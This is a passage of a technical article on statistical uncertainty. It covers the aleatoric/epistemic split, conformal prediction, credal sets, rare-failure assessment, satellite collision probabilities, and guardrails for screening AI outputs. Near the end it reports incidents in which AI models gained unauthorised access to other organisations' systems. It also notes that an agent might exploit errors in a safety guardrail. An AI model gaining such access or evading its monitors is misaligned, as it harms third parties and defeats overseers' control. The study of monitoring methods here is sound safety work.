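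The total width of an interval does not show whether more measurements would narrow it. A third alloy, with thousands of measurements and a noise variance of 2, would have a Bayesian interval as wide as the new alloy's, ±2.33. Nine more measurements would narrow the new alloy's interval to ±1.73 but leave the third alloy's practically unchanged.

For categories, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero bits for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin. It splits in a similar way:

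$$H(y^*\mid x,\text{data})=E_\theta\big[H(y^*\mid x,\theta)\big]+I(y^*;\theta\mid x,\text{data}).$$

The last term is the mutual information, the average amount by which learning $\theta$ would reduce the entropy of the label. Suppose two parameter values are equally plausible and the predictive probability that a patient is sick is 50%, so the label has one bit of entropy. If both values give 50%, the whole bit is noise. If one gives 10% and the other 90%, noise accounts for 0.47 bits, the average entropy under the two values, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from not knowing which value is right.

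### Where the model's own errors go

Neither formula has a term for the possibility that the whole model is wrong. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a parabola, the inputs lie between $-1$ and 1 and the true noise variance is 0.09. With ample data, the posterior settles on one line, so the epistemic term goes to zero. The estimated noise variance approaches 0.179, about half of which comes from the curve's departure from the line. The analyst would conclude that nothing more can be learned, although fitting a parabola would halve the variance.

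Outside the range of the training data, the split captures almost none of the error. With 1,000 training cases, the epistemic variance at $x=2$ is about 0.002, which corresponds to an error of about 0.05 in the predicted mean, but the actual error is 3.67. If the analyst had fixed the noise variance at its true value, neither term would reflect the curvature, even between $-1$ and 1.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) demonstrates the first problem on a two-class task with a curved class boundary and known true probabilities. With 20,000 training cases, neural networks with one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data would not have removed this excess uncertainty, so it would normally count as noise, but it disappeared with wider networks. With only 200 training cases, the wide networks were overconfident instead.

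A predictively oriented posterior can lead to the opposite mistake. In the earlier example, where the model fixes the noise variance at 1 but the true value is 4, this posterior matches the spread of the outcomes by keeping a variance of 3 for the mean. The formula would then count three quarters of the noise as lack of knowledge, although no amount of data would remove it.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in a position paper, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, that common methods for separating epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) from irreducible noise do not capture the model's bias. As Alamri and colleagues explain, Jiménez and colleagues count this bias as epistemic uncertainty.

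The split can also be inaccurate when the model is right. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out that with finite data the mutual information only estimates how much entropy further data would remove. The model has to simulate those further data, and with few observations it may simulate them badly. In the paper's simple examples, the estimate was far off for small samples, even though the model would have found the true distribution with enough data.

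Analysts usually can't compute exact posteriors for neural networks, so they often measure how much several separately trained networks disagree. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this disagreement can be nearly unrelated to the epistemic term. If training leads every network to the same predictor, their disagreement is zero even when the epistemic term is positive. If the networks fit a fixed data set exactly, their disagreement can reflect only their random starting weights. In one experiment, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true epistemic term stayed constant.

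The two estimates are also hard to separate in practice. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 post on the ICLR machine learning conference blog, reports that Mucsányi and colleagues tested 12 methods and found a rank correlation between 0.8 and 0.999 for each method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, a task meant for epistemic estimates.

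### Scores that widen where data are sparse

A conformal analyst can use a Bayesian estimate of epistemic uncertainty without relying on it for marginal coverage. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, do this with a method called EPICSCORE. It starts from any ordinary score $s(x,y)$ and splits the calibration set into two parts:

1. Fit a Bayesian model to the scores in the first part, to predict how large the score will be at each input.
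2. Replace each score with its percentile in that model's posterior predictive distribution, $s'(x,y)=F(s(x,y)\mid x,\text{first part})$.
3. Apply split conformal prediction to the new scores, using the second part to set the threshold.

Where data are sparse, the posterior predictive distribution of the score is usually more spread out, so the same percentile corresponds to a larger error. If the Bayesian model had the correct error variances for the two alloys, 1.01 and 2, a threshold at the 90th percentile would produce intervals of ±1.65 and ±2.33, the same as the Bayesian ones.

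The usual marginal coverage guarantee holds however bad the Bayesian model of the scores is. Cabezas and colleagues also prove that coverage at each input approaches the target as the calibration set grows, provided that the model's predictive distribution converges to the true distribution of the scores at every input. The second result does not guarantee coverage in regions without data, where the interval's width depends on the prior and on how the model extrapolates.

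Cabezas and colleagues first illustrate their method, EPICSCORE, with a simulated regression in which few training inputs lie between 7 and 8. Ordinary split conformal intervals stayed narrow there. So did the intervals from two methods that adapt to the noise level, because those methods had too few cases to estimate the noise properly. The EPICSCORE intervals widened. Cabezas and colleagues judged this from a plot, so it shows that EPICSCORE responds to sparse data but not that the wider intervals had the right coverage.

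Cabezas and colleagues also tested EPICSCORE on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a coverage target of 80%. They compared it with adaptive prediction sets, which add labels in order of estimated probability. When they grouped the test images by the size of their prediction sets, coverage in the worst group was 73.4% for EPICSCORE and 55.3% for adaptive prediction sets. EPICSCORE also gave larger sets to the 150 most unusual images, while the comparison method never returned more than 20 labels. This part of the test measured only the size of the sets, not how often they contained the right label.

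Cabezas and colleagues compared methods on 13 standard regression data sets, using a score that adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width. The best version of EPICSCORE was among the leading methods on 12 of them. But much of its advantage over split conformal prediction with the absolute error probably comes from adapting to uneven noise. On the five data sets where this advantage was largest, the better of two methods that adapt only to noise achieved 88% to 97% of it.

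*CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) calibrates estimates of both kinds of uncertainty together. Across 17 data sets, its intervals kept the stated coverage and were on average 28.2% and 17.4% narrower than those of two individually calibrated baselines. These results are averages over whole data sets, so they provide little evidence of how the method performs in sparse regions.

### Prediction sets from sets of distributions

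A model can return a credal set, which is a set of plausible distributions over labels, instead of a single distribution. A common way to build one is to take the predictions of several networks and all mixtures of those predictions. The set is large for inputs on which the networks disagree.

*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn a credal set into the smallest prediction set that has the target coverage under every distribution in the credal set. Suppose one network gives a patient a 90% chance of being healthy and another gives 50%. A 90% prediction set based on the average, 70%, would always include "healthy" and would randomly include "sick" two thirds of the time. If the second network were right, this set's coverage would be only 83%. The new method includes "sick" 80% of the time, which gives at least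 90% coverage whichever network is right.

In general, the method chooses a probability $b_k$ of including each label $k$. It makes the expected size $\sum_k b_k$ as small as possible, subject to

$$\sum_k b_k\,\pi_k\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every distribution }\pi\text{ in the credal set}.$$

If the true distribution is always in the credal set, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ at every input. This guarantee doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility theorem, because it assumes the credal sets are right. If they contain the true distribution for 80% of inputs, coverage reaches $1-\alpha$ for at least those 80%.

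When nobody knows how often the credal sets are right, Javanmardi and colleagues replace $1-\alpha$ in the constraint with a level they choose by conformal risk control. The loss is one if coverage at an input is below 90% and zero otherwise. They can compute this loss because they have a distribution of labels for each calibration case, estimated from many human annotators. A single label per case would not reveal the coverage at an input. The method then guarantees that a new input has at least 90% coverage with a probability of at least 90%, averaged over calibration sets.

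The tests used CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), ChaosNLI (pairs of sentences in three classes) and QualityMRI (medical scans in two classes). Each table cell shows the share of inputs with at least 90% coverage, then the average set size.

| Calibration | CIFAR-10 | ChaosNLI | QualityMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52%, 1.09 | 61%, 2.00 | 33%, 1.36 |
| With label distributions | 90%, 1.45 | 91%, 2.40 | 94%, 1.93 |
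| With single labels | 52%, 1.09 | 90%, 2.35 | 77%, 1.81 |

Without calibration, the CIFAR-10 sets had 90% coverage overall, but coverage was below 90% for almost half the images. The networks' disagreement alone was therefore a poor predictor of which images needed larger sets. Calibration with label distributions met the guarantee on all three data sets, but for the medical scans it did so by returning both labels nearly every time. Calibration with single labels treats the observed label as certain, so its guarantee is only approximate, and this calibration had no effect on CIFAR-10. The table covers all test inputs, so it does not show how well the method works for inputs unlike the training data.

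Another option is to calibrate the credal sets themselves. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) uses conformal prediction to make them contain the true distribution at a chosen rate, again with label distributions as calibration data. When Javanmardi and colleagues built prediction sets from such credal sets on CIFAR-10, the prediction sets contained an average of 6.55 of the ten labels at a 90% rate. At a 70% rate, they averaged 1.18 labels, and 84% of images still had at least 90% coverage.

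Caprio (2025), in *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction*, instead derives a credal set from a conformal predictor. Under certain conditions, a full conformal set equals the highest-density region of this credal set. The credal set also gives upper and lower probabilities for other events. The upper probability of an event is the largest conformal p-value among its outcomes. For Czuber's counts, the largest p-value for any count of 10 or less was 2 in 20, so the lower and upper probabilities of such a count are zero and 10%.

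*Quantifying Epistemic Predictive Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use conformal prediction to measure the uncertainty that comes from having several plausible predictive models. The choice of score still matters. If split conformal prediction uses the absolute error as its score, the p-values fall off in the same way around every prediction, so the credal sets for the common alloy and the new one would have the same spread.

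### Whether the division is well defined

Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty comes in two kinds. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many things, including a model's uncertainty, the amount of it that more data would remove, the model's accuracy and the spread of real outcomes. They would start from a decision and its loss function, and define uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects from the best available action. This is the variance for squared error and the entropy for log loss. The reducible part is the expected fall in this loss after collecting data in a specified way.

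The ICLR post gives an example in which two accepted definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Suppose a learner has narrowed a coin's chance of heads to either 0 or 1 and considers both equally plausible. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum of one bit if it means disagreement between plausible models, measured by mutual information, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still plausible, because only two are left. A learner who considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally plausible has many more models to rule out, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits.

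Young proves that mutual information, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, also conflicts with the standard definition, under which uncertainty is epistemic if more data can reduce it. In the proof, a hidden fair coin determines every label in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where the labels are unrelated to the coin. For a new case in the first region, the mutual information is one bit however much training data there is. By this measure, all the uncertainty is epistemic, but by the definition none of it is, because more training data cannot reduce it. A single observation from the first region would remove it. The example of the two alloys is similar, since under independent priors the analyst would learn nothing about the new alloy from a million more measurements of the common one. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that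 more of the same data can remove and a part that requires data from elsewhere.

Yusuf Sale and other researchers defended the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in 2026. According to Alamri and colleagues, they argue that its alleged failures are faults of particular formulas, and that the division is always relative to a stated set-up, which specifies whether the analyst can collect more data, add inputs or use a richer model. The same uncertainty can then be aleatoric in one set-up and epistemic in another. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is noise in most models but largely predictable for someone who knows the coin's exact physical state.

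This defence avoids Young's contradiction by giving up the idea that "reducible" always means reducible by more of the same data. Bickford Smith and colleagues also make reducibility depend on how the data are collected, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether the old terms are still useful. Alamri and colleagues would keep them, provided that the analyst names the resource that could reduce the uncertainty and separately checks how far the model is from reality. For the new alloy, that resource is another measurement of the same alloy, and for the straight line it is a model that can fit a curve.

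## What each approach can say about very rare errors

Some uses, such as the safety software of a nuclear power plant, need error rates far below the 10% used in most examples so far. If the target is one error in a million and the analyst has 1,000 cases, a conformal set has to contain every possible outcome. A Bayesian model can still give a probability of one in a million, but that number comes mostly from the model and the prior.

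### The lowest error rate conformal prediction can guarantee

With $n$ calibration cases, the split conformal threshold is finite only if

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With $n$ calibration cases, a split conformal set contains every outcome if $\alpha$ is smaller than $1/(n+1)$. An error rate of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 calibration cases, or that many in each class if thresholds are class-wise. Full conformal prediction has the same limit, because the new case counts towards its own p-value.

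Even with 999,999 calibration cases, conformal prediction guarantees a miss rate of at most one in a million only on average over calibration sets. The threshold is then the largest calibration score, and by the Beta law, the miss rate would exceed one in a million for 37% of calibration sets. An analyst who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than that needs about three million cases.

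The floor comes from exchangeability. Suppose exactly one of $n+1$ cases is an extreme outlier, in a random position. The new case is the outlier with probability $1/(n+1)$, and when it is, the other $n$ cases contain no sign of it. A method that guarantees an error rate below $1/(n+1)$ has to allow for this possibility, so it can't exclude any outcome.

### Zero failures and the choice of prior

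Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent trials without failing, and its failure rate $\theta$ is unknown. A Beta$(a,1)$ prior has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}$, and after $n$ passes the probability that the next trial fails is

$$\frac{a}{n+1+a}.$$

With a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), the estimated chance of failure is about 1 in 1,000, almost the same as the conformal floor. With Beta(0.01,1), it is about 1 in 100,000. More passes lower both estimates, but the second stays about a hundred times smaller. A single failure would bring them within a factor of two of each other.

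The second prior yields a low number because it assigns 87% probability to failure rates below one in a million before any trials, and 50% to rates below one in $10^{30}$.

Beta(0.01,1) predicted the run of passes far better than the uniform prior did, but that doesn't necessarily support this optimism. The uniform prior did badly because it gave most of its weight to high failure rates, which the trials have ruled out. The table adds a prior that doesn't do this.

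| Prior for the failure rate | Probability it gave to 1,000 passes | Next trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 in 500 | 43% | 1 in 1,500 |
| Beta(0.01,1) | 93% | 1 in 100,000 |

The forecasts from the last two priors differ by a factor of about 70, but the data favour one prior over the other by only about two to one. A thousand trials are too few to distinguish between very small failure rates. The chance of passing them all is 99% if the rate is 1 in 100,000 and 90% if it is 1 in 10,000.

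### Extrapolating into the tails

With numerical outcomes, the shape of the model's tails has the same kind of influence. Under a normal model, an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of lying more than 4.9 standard deviations from the mean. Under a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, that distance is about 75 standard deviations. The two models' 90% intervals differ much less, extending 1.64 and 1.36 standard deviations either side of the mean, respectively.

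If the outcomes follow the t distribution, about one in 290 will fall outside the normal model's one-in-a-million bound. The analyst would probably notice an error this large, since there is a 97% chance that at least one of 1,000 outcomes will fall outside the bound.

A rarer fault is harder to find. Suppose the outcomes are normal except that one in 10,000 is a gross error, perhaps from a faulty sensor. A sample of 1,000 then has a 90% chance of containing no gross errors, in which case it would look normal. The bound would still fail about a hundred times as often as the model implies.

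### The worst prior that fits a few stated beliefs

Software reliability researchers, including Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao, have developed a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the usual challenge with Bayesian methods as specifying a full prior that captures all of an assessor's beliefs and nothing else. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few probabilities that the evidence supports, and the method finds the worst answer that any prior consistent with them can give.

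In a simple case that Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo studied, the assessor states only the probability that the software has no faults and will never fail. Suppose this is 90%, perhaps because of a careful analysis of the code. The worst prior puts the other 10% on a single failure rate $x$. After $n$ passes, the probability that the software fails next time is at most

$$\max_x\ \frac{0.1\,x(1-x)^n}{0.9+0.1\,(1-x)^n}\ \approx\ \frac{0.039}{n}.$$

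The worst failure rate $x$ is slightly above $1/n$, because software with a much higher rate would probably have failed already, and a much lower rate poses little danger. After 1,000 passes the bound is about 1 in 25,000. It reaches one in a million after about 39,000 passes, far fewer than the 999,999 cases that conformal prediction needs.

The assessor needs fewer tests because of the stated 90%. To claim one in a million after only 1,000 passes, the assessor would have to start out 99.7% sure that the software can never fail. A single failure would invalidate the argument, because it would prove that the software has a fault. The assessor has said nothing about how often faulty software fails, so the worst-case probability of another failure would then be 100%.

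Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of stated ranges, with or without past failures. One example keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate (up to 1 in 1,000,000, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above that). The goal is a 99% probability that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. This takes 4,602 demands without a failure under the full uniform prior, but 46,861 under the worst prior with the same three probabilities. Most of the apparent evidence for reliability therefore came from the uniform prior's shape within the ranges, which an assessor may have no reason to believe.

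Salako and Muhammad stress that the most conservative prior for predicting future failures can differ from the most conservative prior for another claim, such as the claim in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that the failure rate is below a given level. Their calculations also assume independent trials, and they cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

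### Satellite collisions and false confidence

In satellite tracking, the Bayesian probability of a collision can be low because the data are poor. Operators estimate how far apart two objects will pass and compute this probability. A common rule is to consider an avoidance manoeuvre if it exceeds 1 in 10,000.

Let $R$ be the combined radius of the two objects, $D$ the estimated miss distance, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the tracking error in each of the two directions that matter. With normal errors, a flat prior for the relative position and $\sigma$ much larger than $R$, the computed probability is approximately

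$$p\approx\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\,e^{-D^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

For a combined radius of 10 m and an estimated miss of 500 m, it changes with the tracking error as follows:

| Tracking error | 100 m | 350 m | 1,000 m | 5,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed collision probability | 0.00000002 | 0.00015 | 0.00004 | 0.000002 |

Once the tracking error exceeds about 350 m, poorer tracking makes the encounter look safer, which engineers call probability dilution. With an error of 1,000 m, the computed collision probability can't exceed 0.00005 even if the tracking data point to a direct hit, so no result from such data could trigger a manoeuvre.

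We can also calculate how often the rule detects a real collision. If the objects are heading for a direct hit, $D^2/(2\sigma^2)$ has a standard exponential distribution, so the exponential factor in the formula is uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that $p$ exceeds a threshold $T$ is therefore

$$1-\frac{2T\sigma^2}{R^2},$$

or zero if this is negative. For the 10 m radius and a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the detection rate is 98% at an error of 100 m, 50% at 500 m and zero above 707 m. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated 10,000 direct hits with a 100 m error and found that the rule dismissed 2% of them, as the formula predicts. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, averaged the detection rate over the tracking records of three missions and got 71%, 39% and 70%.

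In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) trace the problem to a general property of posterior distributions. Their theorem states that, whatever the true parameter value, there is a false statement to which the posterior will almost always give a high probability. It applies to any posterior with a bounded density. To prove it, they take a region around the true value so small that its posterior probability is almost always below, say, 1%. The statement that the parameter lies outside this region is false, but its posterior probability is almost always above 99%. When tracking is poor, "the satellites will not collide" is a statement of this kind, because the region in which they collide is tiny compared with the tracking error.

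Balch and colleagues conclude that on such probabilities "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong". They recommend drawing a confidence region around each object's predicted position and manoeuvring whenever the two regions overlap. With regions of four standard deviations, this rule would miss at most about 0.23% of collisions. Poor tracking enlarges the regions, so the operator can no longer rule out a collision. A conformal set similarly grows to include every outcome when there are too few cases.

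### Replies to the theorem

The theorem alone is a weak argument against Bayesian inference, because few people care whether a parameter lies outside a tiny region around its unknown true value. Martin, who helped prove the theorem, concedes in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) that the existence of such statements is in a sense "obvious". The paper also has a more useful result. With normal data and a flat prior, if the true value lies on the edge of a convex region, such as a disc, the posterior tends to give too much probability to the outside. Two satellites on course for a glancing collision fit this description. In Martin's two-dimensional example, where the true distance is 1, the posterior always gives more than 60% probability to the false claim that the distance is greater than 1.

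Other statisticians blame the flat prior. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, point out that a flat prior over an infinite plane amounts to believing that the second object will pass infinitely far away. They see dilution as how an estimate normally behaves when the data are noisy, and prefer to estimate the miss distance. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, describe that distance with a confidence distribution, which assigns probabilities so that its intervals have exact coverage. In their example, the collision radius is 2, the observed distance is 5 and the tracking error is 2.5. The Bayesian probability of a collision is about 5%, while the confidence distribution gives 22%.

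Balch and colleagues replied that their theorem covers confidence distributions too. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) disputes this because the theorem assumes a bounded density, and this confidence distribution can put positive probability on a distance of exactly zero.

A Bayesian can also answer that the detection rate and the computed probability describe different groups of encounters. The detection rate is the share of real collisions that the rule catches, while the computed probability is, if the prior is right, the share of encounters with the same tracking data that end in a collision. If true positions are spread evenly, only about one in 20,000 encounters with a 1,000 m error and a predicted direct hit will be a collision. The computed probability of 0.00005 would then be accurate, even though a rule based on it would miss every collision at that level of tracking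 error.

In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman defend NASA's use of the computed probability on practical grounds. They compare a poorly tracked encounter to two cars somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, but nobody has evidence that they are far apart. A low probability from poor data therefore supports no conclusion about safety, and NASA's default in such cases is not to manoeuvre. Manoeuvres interrupt missions and carry their own risks, and about 95% of potential collisions involve debris too small to track anyway.

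The alternatives would require many more manoeuvres. Hejduk and colleagues examined about 11,000 past encounters, concentrating on the poorly tracked ones. One day before closest approach, 33 of these required action under the usual rule, and 335 did under a rule based on 95% confidence regions. Morris and colleagues describe a test in which a collision is assumed unless the data strongly contradict it. They report that this test could detect 99.99% of collisions at any level of tracking error, but would require about eight times as many manoeuvres.

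A better prior might make the computed probabilities match real collision frequencies. Carpenter and colleagues suggest estimating one from past encounters, using a gamma distribution for the squared miss distance. When Morris and colleagues tried a similar approach on data from the Hubble Space Telescope, the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their own implementation. They also point out that most past encounters had large miss distances, while the collision risk depends on the distribution very close to zero. Even if the prior fit the past encounters well, its values near zero would therefore depend on its assumed shape, just as the one-in-a-million bound depended on the choice between a normal and a Student's t model.

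## Which failure is worse in high-stakes AI systems

An AI developer, like a satellite operator, has to weigh missed disasters against needless precautions. Suppose a classifier sorts 10,000 outputs of an AI system into "harmless" and "severe", and 10 of them are severe, perhaps because they contain working instructions for an attack. Missing a severe output is far worse than having a person review a harmless one.

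### Ten severe outputs in 10,000

A 99% marginal coverage guarantee allows an average of 100 misses in 10,000 outputs. If 10 of those outputs are severe and the rest are harmless, a classifier that always returns the set "harmless" has 99.9% coverage but misses every severe output.

A skilled classifier may not do much better. Suppose it gives each output a suspicion level, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless outputs and 3 for severe ones, and converts these levels into correct probabilities. If the score is one minus a label's estimated probability and the coverage target is 99%, split conformal prediction includes "severe" in the sets of practically none of the 10 severe outputs. About three of them get the set "harmless" and seven get an empty set, as do about 90 harmless outputs. An operator who treated empty sets as alarms would catch seven severe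 outputs by reviewing 97, but the coverage guarantee does not ensure this.

Class-wise conformal prediction guarantees coverage for severe outputs because it computes their threshold from severe calibration examples alone. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 of these examples. With fewer, every set includes "severe", and all 10,000 outputs go to review. If one output in 1,000 is severe, finding 99 examples by random sampling means labelling about 99,000 outputs. The 99% guarantee is an average over calibration sets. An analyst who wants 95% confidence that a particular threshold covers at least 99% of severe outputs needs 299 examples.

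Real incidents can be much rarer than this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found those four again and no others of similar or worse severity. Four examples are too few even for a 90% class-wise guarantee, which needs nine.

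Even with enough examples, the guarantee can require a lot of review. In the illustration, catching 99% of severe outputs means sending a quarter of the harmless ones, about 2,500, to review. Catching 90% means sending about 430. If one severe output in 20 looked exactly like a harmless one, catching 99% would mean reviewing 80% of all outputs.

A Bayesian model could use the same suspicion levels but assume that one output in a million is severe, when the real rate is one in 1,000. If the operator reviews every output that the model gives more than a 1% probability of being severe, they catch 0.6 of the 10 severe outputs on average, so they usually miss at least nine. With the correct rate, the same rule would catch seven or eight, and the operator would also review about 116 outputs that aren't severe.

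The wrong rate lowers every probability but leaves the outputs in the same order. Class-wise conformal prediction would therefore give the same sets with the wrong rate as with the right one, if the analyst has enough severe examples.

### Detection, data, cost and change

The table compares the three procedures on four tests.

| | 99% marginal coverage | 99% class-wise coverage | Bayesian model with a wrong rate |
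|---|---|---|---|
| Can users detect the failure? | Only by counting misses among severe outputs | Yes, because too many outputs go to review | Yes, by labelling a random sample |
| Does more data cure it? | No | Yes, if the data include enough severe outputs | Yes, but slowly if the prior is strong |
| Does it fall on the costly cases? | It can miss all of them | It misses about 1% of them | It misses most of them |
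| Does the method survive a change in conditions? | Not in general | If only the share of severe outputs changes | Only if the model is right about the new conditions |

An audit of 1,000 randomly sampled outputs has a 63% chance of including at least one severe output. Under the Bayesian model, that chance is only 0.1%, so finding one is strong evidence against the model. The same audit would not contradict the marginal coverage claim, because that claim is true.

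If people check only the outputs that the Bayesian model selects for review, they will find about one severe output in every two batches of 10,000 and almost no false alarms, so the system may seem excellent. Their one clue to the problem is that the model typically gives the selected outputs only a few per cent probability of being severe, yet nearly all of them are.

The stronger the prior, the more slowly data correct the wrong rate. Suppose the prior has a mean of one in a million and carries as much weight as a million observations. After 10,000 labelled outputs, 10 of them severe, the estimated rate is still 1 in 92,000. With the same mean but the weight of 1,000 observations, the estimate becomes 1 in 1,100. No amount of data would correct a model whose likelihood treats some severe outputs as harmless. More calibration data bring marginal coverage closer to 99%, but they do not move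 the misses away from the severe outputs.

### A cautious Bayesian guardrail

The Bayesian model above failed because it had one confident view of the rate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose to judge an AI system's actions by the most worrying theory that is still plausible. A theory here is a complete probability model of the data, which also gives the probability that an action causes harm. Their guardrail works in three steps:

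1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory that holds at least a share $a$ of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it.
3. Block the action if any of these theories gives a probability of harm above a chosen limit.

Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability. If $a<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at every time and for every action $x$:

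$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*,\text{data})\ \le\ \max_{\tau\ \text{kept}}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,\text{data}).$$

The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. When the data come from $\tau^*$, whether or not they are exchangeable, this inverse does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, which is more than $a$, and step 2 keeps the theory throughout.

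Suppose the posterior gives 99.9% to the theory that one output in a million is severe and 0.1% to the theory that one in 1,000 is severe. The ordinary posterior predictive probability of a severe output is about two in a million. If the true theory had a prior probability of 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, the share $a$ must be below 0.0005. The guardrail then keeps both theories and uses one in 1,000, which is 500 times the posterior predictive probability.

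For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound that uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. The bound holds after enough observations, but the theorem does not give the number needed.

Both bounds require the true theory to have some prior probability. If severe outputs look suspicious under every theory in the model, even the most cautious theory will miss severe outputs that don't look suspicious. The analyst also cannot check that $a$ is small enough, because $P(\tau^*)$ is unknown. Conservative Bayesian inference has a similar weakness, since its worst case depends on the beliefs the assessor states.

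Choosing a very small $a$ makes the guardrail safer but may leave the system unable to act. Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times. The options' average rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, and a reward above a fixed limit causes an explosion that ends the game. With a very small $a$, the guardrail blocked almost every option, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little reward. With $a$ near 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a guardrail based on the ordinary posterior predictive probability.

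The game was a favourable setting for the ordinary guardrail because the hidden values came from the agent's prior. It therefore shows the downside of caution but does not test how either guardrail performs when the model is wrong. Small risks also added up in the game. With a limit of 10% per choice, even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions. Over 25 choices at that limit, the chance of an explosion would be 93%.

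A working guardrail would also have to approximate posteriors, probably with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit them.

### Prediction sets for risk-averse decisions

A prediction set contains less information than a probability distribution, but for one kind of decision this doesn't matter. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider someone who wants a result that is good enough with high probability. This person chooses an action $a(x)$ for each input together with a floor $\nu(x)$ for its utility, and makes the average floor as high as possible subject to

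$$P\big(u(a(X),Y)\ge\nu(X)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

where $u$ is the utility of an action given the outcome. In finance, such a floor is known as value at risk.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy can always be implemented by forming a prediction set with marginal coverage $1-\alpha$ and choosing the action with the best worst case among the outcomes in the set. The set can be built from the best policy by including every outcome for which that policy's utility reaches the floor. By the constraint, this set contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and the policy's worst case within it is no lower than the floor. If $\alpha$ is below 50% and the person knows only the sets and their coverage, this rule is also the best response to the worst possible data source. For someone who maximises average utility, calibrated probabilities are the right input instead.

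Suppose releasing an output is worth 100 if it is harmless and 0 if it is severe, while reviewing it is worth 90 either way. The rule releases an output if its set contains only "harmless", and reviews it if the set includes "severe". The best sets include "severe" when its probability exceeds some cutoff. Maximising average utility gives a cutoff of 10%, because releasing is then worth $100\times0.9=90$ on average, the same as reviewing. The risk-averse method instead adjusts the cutoff on calibration cases until the sets have the required coverage. A poor predictive model lowers the floors but not the coverage, as long as the cases are exchangeable.

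This result supports prediction sets only for people who have this objective. With $\alpha=1\%$, the best policy in the example is to release all 10,000 outputs, because a floor of 100 then holds 99.9% of the time. This would be true however bad a severe output was, since value at risk doesn't depend on the size of losses that are rarer than $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.01% would allow an average of one missed severe output in 10,000, but the $1/(n+1)$ lower limit on $\alpha$ means this needs at least 9,999 labelled outputs.

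Kiyani and colleagues note that their approach can also give guarantees within groups of inputs that the analyst specifies in advance. This helps if severe outputs come mainly from a recognisable kind of request. But severity is a property of the outcome, so any group defined by inputs may miss some severe outputs or include others that aren't severe.

### Calibrating at the last step

AI systems often pass one component's prediction to another before anyone acts on it. Datta and colleagues advise keeping conformal calibration for the last step, and this advice matters most in such systems.

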